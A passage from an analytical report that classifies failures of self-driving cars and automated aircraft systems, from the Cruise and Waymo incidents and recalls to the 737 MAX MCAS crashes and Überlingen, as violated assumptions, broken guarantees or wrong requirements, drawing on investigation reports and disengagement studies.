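Uber could have discovered that this assumption was unreliable by reviewing recordings from the camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely did. About five months before the crash, the company had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

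The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and detect its failures less reliably when failures are rare. The assumption that the driver is attentive can therefore become less likely to be true as the controller improves. A driver who has seen the car handle a road correctly many times has less reason to expect trouble on the next trip.

Tesla's Autopilot relies on the same assumption in cars driven by the public. It is a Level 2 system, meaning it can control the car and respond to slowing traffic, but the driver must watch constantly. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road near Williston, Florida. The NTSB found that the probable cause included driver inattention and overreliance on automation, and it reached the same finding about a crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018.

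The Williston crash counts as a violated assumption under both boundaries. A Level 2 system leaves some hazards to the driver, so missing the lorry would break a guarantee only if Tesla had required the system to detect it. An attentive driver would presumably have braked for the lorry, so the crash would not have happened if the assumption that the driver was paying attention had been true. One could reasonably object that a design is unsafe if it depends on attention that drivers predictably fail to give, which would make the requirement wrong too.

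After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting whether the driver is engaged and to alert drivers who are not. Such a system is a runtime monitor for the assumption that the driver is paying attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a monitor of this kind, a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

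Some crashes of cars with self-driving software should not be counted as failures of autonomous systems. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports on a Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The automated controller was therefore not setting the speed, though one could argue that the car should refuse such a command on a residential street. An analyst with only the driver's statement would have attributed the crash to the software.

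### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

Removing the driver also removes the assumption that the driver is watching, but the car must then handle the aftermath of a crash by itself. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities regulator a report on the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent as an annex. Exponent reconstructed the sequence as follows, with times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her:

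1. At 2.9 seconds before impact, a Nissan in the next lane hit the woman, who was crossing against the signal. The Cruise car had correctly identified and tracked both of them. It was travelling at 17.6 mph.
2. At 0.78 seconds before impact, she landed in the Cruise car's lane. The car's software was by then classifying and tracking her only intermittently.
3. At 0.25 seconds before impact, the car began to brake and steer because it had detected something in the space ahead. It hit her at 18.6 mph.
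4. On impact, the software registered a collision with the side of the car, although she was in front of it. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had a view only of her raised leg, and the software used an inaccurate estimate of her position.
5. At about 1.8 seconds after impact, the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled forward and dragged her about 6 m, reaching 7.7 mph.
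6. At 5.8 seconds after impact, a growing mismatch between the rotation of the left rear wheel and that of the other wheels put the car into a fault state that required an immediate stop. It came to rest three seconds later.

The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was meant to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane. Its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

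Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. Under the narrow boundary, the dragging resulted from the false assumptions that the reported point of impact was correct and that the map was accurate. Under the wide boundary, the machine failed to meet its guarantee, because the collision sensing and the map are part of the machine.

Cruise recalled the software the following month. In the recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company described a defect that could make the car pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision" response. The car could have a defect without a software fault because "defect" referred to the behaviour of the whole car, which did something Cruise did not want, while the part that chose the manoeuvre followed its rules.

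Koopman (2024), an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if the car had waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This seems right even for a real side collision, because a person hit by the side of a car may end up partly underneath it. The rule that let the car move before anyone had checked was therefore also wrong, although a correct report of the impact would have been enough to prevent the dragging in this case.

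Before the first impact, the software considered whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the car's path, but not whether they might collide with each other. The safety argument therefore relied on the assumption that no crash next to the car's lane would throw someone into it. The impact counts as a violated assumption under both boundaries, because the designers had left out such a collision and the sensors had not missed it.

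Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point, when the Cruise car was still about 23 m away. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found several opportunities to avoid hitting her. A human driver might well have reacted too slowly, as Exponent argues, but software can brake sooner than a surprised person.

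Exponent relied on Cruise for most of its evidence and could not guarantee that the company's data and documents were complete. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. According to FreightWaves, Cruise admitted in November 2024 to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company had left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. These facts are a reason for caution about the conclusion that there were no software faults, though they do not show that Exponent's technical findings are wrong.

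### A child hit in Santa Monica

A more recent collision shows how the code can depend on a few missing facts. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) bases its preliminary account partly on video from the school and the car.

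Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph and braked, but hit her with its front right, then stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

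The Washington Times (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the system detected the child and slowed the car. If it braked as soon as she came into view, the controller may have done everything its designers required. No moving car can stop in time for someone who appears closer than its stopping distance, which at 17 mph, with braking of 7 m/s², is 4.1 m even without any delay. Any guarantee that a car passing a queue will not hit anyone must therefore rest on the assumption that nobody will run out within that distance, and on this account the girl did so.

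But Waymo could have made the assumption less demanding by requiring a lower speed. At 10 mph, the same braking takes only 1.4 m. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" near a school during drop-off, and said it expected to examine the behaviour Waymo intended there. If Waymo's rules allowed 17 mph in those conditions, the speed requirement may have been wrong.

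The car may also have broken a guarantee. The collision happened in a 25-mph zone, about 12 m beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the lower limit moments earlier. That is plausible but not certain, since the car could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph after it left the zone. The speed record would settle this, and when the car braked would show whether it responded late.

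The official descriptions also differ. NHTSA's opening summary describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026, so the collision's classification remains undetermined under both boundaries.

### Counting causes or counting crashes

Of the other three crashes, those in Tempe and San Francisco had several causes each, which do not all receive the same code.

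| Crash | Contributing cause | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Software misclassified the pedestrian | Violated assumption | Broken guarantee |
| Tempe | Prediction made no allowance for jaywalkers | Violated assumption (contested) | Violated assumption (contested) |
| Tempe | Operator was not watching | Violated assumption | Violated assumption |
| Tempe | No hard braking to soften an impact | Wrong requirement | Wrong requirement |
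| Williston | Driver was not watching | Violated assumption | Violated assumption |
| San Francisco | Planner ignored a possible collision in the next lane | Violated assumption | Violated assumption |
| San Francisco | Car had the wrong point of impact and lane edge | Violated assumption | Broken guarantee |
| San Francisco | Car could move without a remote check | Wrong requirement | Wrong requirement |

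Violated assumptions account for six of the eight causes under the narrow boundary and four under the wide one. These counts depend on how finely an analyst divides the causes. Separating the map error from the misjudged impact, for example, would add another violated assumption to the narrow count and another broken guarantee to the wide one. A longer investigation of the same crash can also uncover more causes.

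Giving each crash a single code avoids that problem but requires choosing one cause. Coding the Tempe crash as operator inattention makes it a violated assumption under both boundaries, while coding it as pedestrian misclassification makes it a broken guarantee under the wide boundary.

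## Disengagement, recall and bug records of self-driving cars

Three kinds of record cover far more events than crash investigations do: the reports companies file when a human takes over from the software in a test car, the recall notices they send to NHTSA, and the bug histories of open-source driving software. None is as detailed as the evidence investigators had for the Tempe crash, so classifying the failures involves more guesswork.

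A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during a test, started by the vehicle or the test driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test there to report their disengagements every year and describe the cause of each. It provides no list of causes to choose from, so researchers have had to invent their own categories.

### The 64 per cent figure

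The most prominent early figure comes from *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues. They used reports covering September 2014 to November 2016, when 144 test cars drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode and disengaged 5,328 times. They compiled a dictionary of phrases from the reports, and a program gave each disengagement the tag whose phrases best matched its description. For example, a frozen software module got the tag "software", and a failure to detect the vehicle ahead got "recognition system". They then grouped the tags into machine learning, computing system and unknown.

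The researchers attributed 64 per cent of disengagements to machine learning, with about 44 per cent from perception and about 20 per cent from planning and control. Under the narrow boundary, the perception failures are violated assumptions, while the planning and control failures look like broken guarantees. But the researchers defined their "planner" tag as a failure to anticipate another driver's behaviour, which is arguably a false belief about the road. They attributed a further 33.6 per cent to the computing system, which includes failed sensors and software crashes.

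The 64 per cent also seems to describe little more than a quarter of the 5,328 disengagements. The published breakdown of causes covers only five manufacturers and omits Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which together reported 3,427 disengagements. Almost all of Tesla's entries in the breakdown are "unknown". The other four manufacturers reported 1,431 disengagements, and multiplying each one's machine-learning shares by its number of disengagements gives a total of 921, which is 64 per cent of 1,431.

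In one of the case studies, the classification of the failure depends on its label in the log. A Waymo prototype in Mountain View, California, decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over and braked, and a car behind hit the prototype. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the log entry for this disengagement was either "recklessly behaving road user" or "incorrect behavior prediction". The first label would make the failure a violated assumption under both boundaries, while the second would make it a broken guarantee under the wide boundary.

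### The 2022 and 2023 reports

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed 14,778 later reports for the US Department of Transportation. They read each distinct description, assigned it to one of six functions of the driving system or to factors outside that system, and counted the reports that used it. The shares below exclude reports with no known cause.

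| Category | Share | Example | Narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% | Wrong estimate of another road user's path | Violated assumption |
| Planning | 21% | Failure to give way | Broken guarantee or wrong requirement |
| System | 17% | Hardware or software fault | Depends on which part failed |
| Perception | 17% | Missed object | Violated assumption |
| Control | 11% | Poor lane keeping | Broken guarantee |
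| Localization | 9% | Map that does not match the road | Violated assumption |
| Outside the system | 1% | Illegal manoeuvre by another driver | Violated assumption |

Perception, prediction and localization, which together provide the controller's picture of the situation, account for 50 per cent of the disengagements. If every system fault also violated an assumption, the share would be 67 per cent, but some of the software faults may have been in the controller itself. Adding only the hardware faults, about 9 per cent of the total, gives 59 per cent.

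Planning and control account for 32 per cent, which is an upper limit for broken guarantees if system faults in the controller are left out. A car that fails to give way may be following a bad rule, but its planner may instead have received wrong information that the test driver did not know about.

Prediction is the most debatable entry. An engineer could reasonably treat it as part of the controller, since choosing an action involves estimating what other people will do. The share of violated assumptions would then fall to about a quarter, before counting any system faults, and the controller's share would be 56 per cent.

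Under the wide boundary, 99 per cent of the disengagements were the vehicle's own failures. That figure may be slightly too high, because some prediction errors probably involved behaviour that the designers never allowed for, as with the pedestrian in Tempe. Those errors would still count as violated assumptions, but the descriptions are too short to identify them.

Khan and colleagues summarise two earlier analyses of California reports that used different categories. One covered 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and attributed 12 per cent to the environment or other road users, compared with 1 per cent here. The gap probably reflects differences in coding rather than a change in road conditions, since analysts can code the same blocked lane as an external condition or as the car's failure to handle it.

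The other analysis covered more than 2,500 reports from 2021 and used ISO's distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies. It attributed 69 per cent of disengagements to insufficiencies and 14 per cent to faults. Half of the insufficiencies concerned the car's model of the world, and 43 per cent its motion plan. This gives some support to the estimate that false information accounts for around half of failures, although many of the same companies presumably wrote these reports.

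### What the disengagement shares leave out

Human drivers started 86 per cent of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023. They were told to take over whenever they had doubts, so many of these events may not have been failures. Companies also differ in what they report. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover and leaves out cases that would have ended harmlessly.

The 14,778 reports contain only 542 distinct descriptions because companies often reused the same wording. Each description accounts for 27 reports on average, so classifying one description differently can move many reports to another category.

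Apple filed 62 per cent of the reports over the two years. The share of its reports attributed to prediction rose from 25 per cent in 2022 to 60 per cent in 2023, while the share attributed to planning fell from 32 to 8 per cent. These shifts may reflect changes in Apple's cars or in how the reports were worded. Khan and colleagues noticed that companies had changed the prompts they gave their drivers for describing a disengagement.

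The results also vary widely between companies. Control problems made up more than half of Waymo's reports in both years, so most of its disengagements would count as broken guarantees under the narrow boundary. Motional attributed at least 90 per cent of its reports to system faults. The combined share for perception, prediction and localization was about 51 per cent in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023, but the similarity may be a coincidence, given how much individual companies' figures changed.

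### Crashes sorted by type

Khan and colleagues planned to follow their study with an analysis of what causes crashes. The nearest equivalent is a set of NHTSA slides (Wiacek, 2026). *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* classifies 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 by how the vehicles collided and what the automated vehicle was doing beforehand, but not by cause.

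In most of the crashes, another vehicle hit the automated one. Of the 1,437 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, 446 were rear-end collisions, and in 97 per cent of those the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Other vehicles also sideswiped or reversed into automated ones, which brings the total to 911 crashes, or 63 per cent.

Crash type alone does not show whether each of the 911 crashes came from a violated assumption about other drivers or from a fault in the automated car or its requirements. In many of them the automated car was standing still, and a stationary car can do little about someone reversing into it. But an automated car can also cause a rear-end collision by stopping abruptly for no good reason.

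The 144 crashes in which the automated car ran forward into something are more informative about the car itself. In 77 per cent of them it hit a stationary or similar object, and in 15 per cent it hit a pedestrian or animal. Wiacek does not explain the crashes in either group, so readers cannot tell whether the car missed the object or commanded braking too late.

### Ordinary bugs during development

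Bug histories record programming errors that disengagement reports rarely describe. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia et al., 2020) examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two large open-source driving programs. The most common causes were incorrectly implemented algorithms and incorrect configurations.

Trying to prove that the code met its requirements would presumably have exposed many of the faulty implementations, so these bugs are mostly potential broken guarantees. They show that ordinary faults are common while a driving program is under development, but not how often such faults remain when the program enters service, because programmers had found and fixed these.

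A bug history is also a poor source of evidence on false assumptions about the world, because programmers record problems they can solve by changing code, not conditions such as a wet road. Rushby also warned that failures from unrecorded assumptions can be mistaken for ordinary bugs. The 499 bugs therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of failures came from violated assumptions.

### Ten recalls

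Recalls concern software already in use. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it. For a robotaxi, the fix is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

In six filings between February 2024 and July 2026, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form blank or entered "NR", for "not reported". The codes below therefore depend on how the companies described the defects and their remedies.

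| Recall | Vehicles | What the software got wrong | Narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | Mispredicted the movement of an articulated bus | Violated assumption |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Mispredicted the movement of a pickup under tow | Violated assumption |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole that the map and perception software had not marked as a hazard | Violated assumption |
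| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | Mispredicted the movement of another car | Violated assumption |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Undetermined |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Violated assumption and wrong requirement |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater | Broken guarantee or wrong requirement |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones | Undetermined |
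| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Undetermined |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Violated assumption (probable) |

Under the narrow boundary, six of the ten recalls involved at least one violated assumption. Recalls are a selected group, though, because companies and regulators tend to act on failures that have attracted attention.

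A pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix is a good example of an unmodelled actor, meaning a person, vehicle or other agent whose presence or behaviour the design did not allow for. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup did not follow directly behind the truck. Waymo's software mispredicted the pickup's path, and one car hit it. Several minutes later, the second car hit it too.

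Waymo described such encounters as exceptionally rare, which suggests that its designers had not planned for them. If so, this is a violated assumption under both boundaries. The second collision also shows why rarity gives a fleet limited protection. Every car runs the same software and relies on the same assumptions, so a situation that causes one car to fail can cause another to fail too.

The utility pole collision required several things to go wrong together. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that a car could hit a pole if all four of these conditions were true:

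1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Either an accurate map or an accurate damage score would have prevented the collision. Waymo corrected both the map and the software. Under the wide boundary, the collision counts as a broken guarantee.

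The recall filing on collisions with gates and chains is too vague to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to the way the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". Under the narrow boundary, bad detection would be a violated assumption, but a bad response would be a broken guarantee or a wrong requirement. Because the filing doesn't separate the two, the count excludes all of these collisions, of which there were at least 16.

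NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40-mph road, slowed down and kept going. Because the car had detected the water, a failure of detection does not explain why it continued. The filing does not establish whether the software failed to stop the car as required or whether its requirements allowed the car to continue.

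The recall over police signals followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Unless the car remembers the last instruction, an argument that it obeys police officers would have to assume that they stay in view. A violated assumption is therefore the most likely code under either boundary.

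### The school-bus rule

The school-bus recall involved a rule that had caused no known trouble until another part of the software changed. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. They drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

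The new prediction method apparently gave the controller false information, which violated an assumption. But the rule was also wrong, because a car should wait for the children even if it really is blocking the bus. As its remedy, Waymo changed the priorities so that staying stopped came first. A proof that the controller followed the old rule would not have prevented any of these events.

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that school officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least five more violations after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district had documented 19 incidents in all. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA is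 examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

The correction to the priority rule may have worked without fixing other causes. Waymo's engineers found the problem while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars had passed buses before the August release. A better rule for responding to a stop arm will not help a car that fails to recognise the arm, for instance.

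### Closed lanes and repeated fixes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes continued through several attempts to fix it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first half of these events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cover the later ones.

| Date (2026) | Event |
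|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones |
| After 19 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
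| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |

California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present. Waymo stopped its freeway service nationwide and filed a new recall on 19 November. At the end of the month the company was still working on a final remedy, according to Rivers.

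Any argument that these cars are safe on freeways rests on the assumption that they will identify a closed lane, from the map or from signs and cones, before entering it. In April this assumption failed for planned closures, and in May it failed at a line of cones. Most of Waymo's changes were meant to make the assumption hold more often. Its software got better at recognising work zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards, but freeway service still depended on the cars recognising closed lanes.

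Part of the June remedy allowed for cars failing to recognize a work zone. Cars would slow down when they detected that they might be in one, and remote staff could give more help once a car had entered. This could reduce the harm from a mistake, but the slowdown still depended on the car detecting a possible work zone.

Unlike the patches, taking the cars off freeways replaces the assumption. Waymo no longer has to assume that its cars will notice every closed freeway lane, only that its map correctly shows which roads are freeways. That is much easier to check, but Waymo has to give up its freeway service, which explains why it tried patches first.

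Restrictions can also fail if they depend on forecasts. After the flood incident, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, so the cars were safe only if Waymo predicted the flooding correctly. Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such restrictions are hard to apply because unexpected situations keep arising. He points out that in all three cases (floods, school buses and work zones), Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and further incidents followed.

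Koopman is right that this pattern casts doubt on how Waymo tests its fixes, but repeated incidents don't prove that a fix had no effect. There were 13 incidents in the April and May events and 11 in October and November, and the fleet had grown in between. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell. The June filing also lists two causes, failing to recognise the work zone "and/or" giving priority to avoiding other hazards, and their mix may have been different in the autumn.

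### How often cars fail

A breakdown of causes does not show how often a car crashes. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That difference would be the same even if false assumptions had caused every injury crash Waymo's cars did have.

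The share of crashes caused by violated assumptions can rise as cars become safer. A fleet might have ten crashes a year, six from violated assumptions and four from broken guarantees. If engineers eliminated all the broken guarantees, the number of crashes would fall to six, but the share caused by violated assumptions would rise from 60 to 100 per cent.

Comparisons with human drivers also have weaknesses. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that the test cars of 2014 to 2016 had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. But their human figure covered only highways and freeways, whereas companies had to report every test-car collision on any road. Waymo's newer figure covers injury crashes and a much more mature system, so the difference between the two results does not measure how much safety changed.

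A self-driving system can also have a low crash rate while one of its assumptions keeps failing. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 or in the school-bus events described in its recall, so neither adds to its count of injury crashes. The workers and children there were still at risk, and California acted before anyone was hurt.

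## Investigations of automated aircraft

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show the regulator what will happen when parts fail, and that analysis often relies on assumptions about how the pilots will respond. Accident investigators can therefore sometimes find the assumption behind a failure in writing, which is rarely possible with the recall notices for self-driving cars.

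Designers also build airliners to keep flying with broken parts. For example, three units may measure the same quantity so that two good ones can outvote a bad one. A fault that the design was supposed to tolerate does not by itself violate an assumption, so an analyst coding the accident has to ask why the aircraft failed to tolerate it.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing all 157. In both accidents, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

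MCAS was there because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

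1. MCAS was active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reading stayed high after they had used the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

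On the Lion Air flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor consistently read about 20° higher than the right one. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference was 59°. MCAS responded to these readings as Boeing had designed it to.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", after pilots had tried it out in a simulator. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, Boeing made four assumptions about pilots:

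- They would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce any increased force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

The simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that caused it, so the pilots in the simulator did not face the distractions that the failure created in the real flights. In those flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree.

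The same Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same sensor fault on its previous trip, so investigators could compare three crews.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several MCAS inputs, then cut power to the stabiliser motor. Restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 inputs in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed |
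| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Countered the first input partly, cut power to the motor, and apparently restored it about half a minute before impact | Crashed |

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. One crew still landed safely, which suggests that such an assumption is better stated as a probability than as something pilots will always do.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to cut power to the motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Knowing the procedure was therefore not enough, even for pilots who, unlike the operator in Tempe, were paying close attention.

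### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It worried that other manufacturers had made the same mistake, because the FAA's guidance let them assume a correct response without saying how to allow for multiple alerts. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations:

1. Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that might accompany a failure, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
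2. Require the same for all other airliner types certified in the United States.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation.
4. Develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the regulations, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for systems that show pilots which failure matters most.
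7. Require such systems on airliners.

The fourth recommendation addresses a problem known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but regulators did not require manufacturers to use them.

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, on condition that operators installed new software and trained their pilots in simulators. MCAS now compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. These changes make the aircraft much less dependent on the crew diagnosing a fault quickly. The recommendations about other aircraft are harder to carry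 out, because someone must first find a reliable way to predict what pilots will do.

### Was the single sensor a design fault?

Many people would blame a faulty requirement, a simpler cause than a mistaken belief about pilots. Boeing let one sensor trigger a function powerful enough to crash the aircraft, although a second sensor was available.

Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would counter it in time. The certification rules allowed a single sensor only because of that rating, since the FAA expects that no single failure will have a catastrophic result. If Boeing had known how crews would respond, it would presumably have had to rate the hazard higher and use both sensors.

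Proving that MCAS met its requirement would not have prevented either crash, but the expected pilot response probably would have. The accidents therefore count as violated assumptions under both boundaries, as the operator's inattention in Tempe did. The requirement does not count as wrong, because the design would have been tolerably safe if everything else had been as its designers expected.

Anyone who thinks no careful designer could have expected this of pilots will disagree with that classification. This objection is serious, but it is in a way compatible with the classification, because relying on an assumption is a design decision. It can be a bad one, particularly when a second sensor could have made most of the assumption unnecessary.

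### Air France 447 and Überlingen

The NTSB compares the 737 MAX crews with the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. Ice had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered.

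French investigators concluded that the sequence of failure messages had not helped the crew to identify the blocked probes quickly or to connect the messages with the right procedure. The aircraft was designed to hand control to the pilots when it lost airspeed data, so its safety depended on the assumption that they could fly without that data. That assumption failed, so the accident counts as a violated assumption under both boundaries.

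The stall warning may have made matters worse. It stopped whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle of attack as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. The rule seems to rest on the assumption that an airliner in flight will never be that slow, much as the Warsaw software relied on the assumption that wheels turn on a runway. It is uncertain whether a continuous warning would have saved the aircraft, so this report does not give the rule its own code.

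A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, after one crew did the opposite of what their automatic system correctly advised. The aircraft had been approaching each other at the same height. Both carried TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and coordinates its advice to the two crews so that one climbs while the other descends. An air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised them to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died.

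TCAS keeps two aircraft apart only if neither crew does the opposite of what it advises. At Überlingen one crew did, so this is another violated assumption under both boundaries. Aviation rules at the time did not state clearly enough that crews should follow TCAS when a controller contradicted it, so the assumption had weak support. Regulators have since clarified the rules, and a later version of TCAS is better at reversing its advice when one aircraft moves the wrong way. The proofs about ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, also depend on assumptions about how pilots respond.

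### The Boeing 777 near Perth

The other cases began inside the aircraft. In Rushby's account of the August 2005 Boeing 777 incident, a restart algorithm allowed for at most one faulty accelerometer, but there were two. That sounds like a violated assumption, though the investigators described the failure differently.

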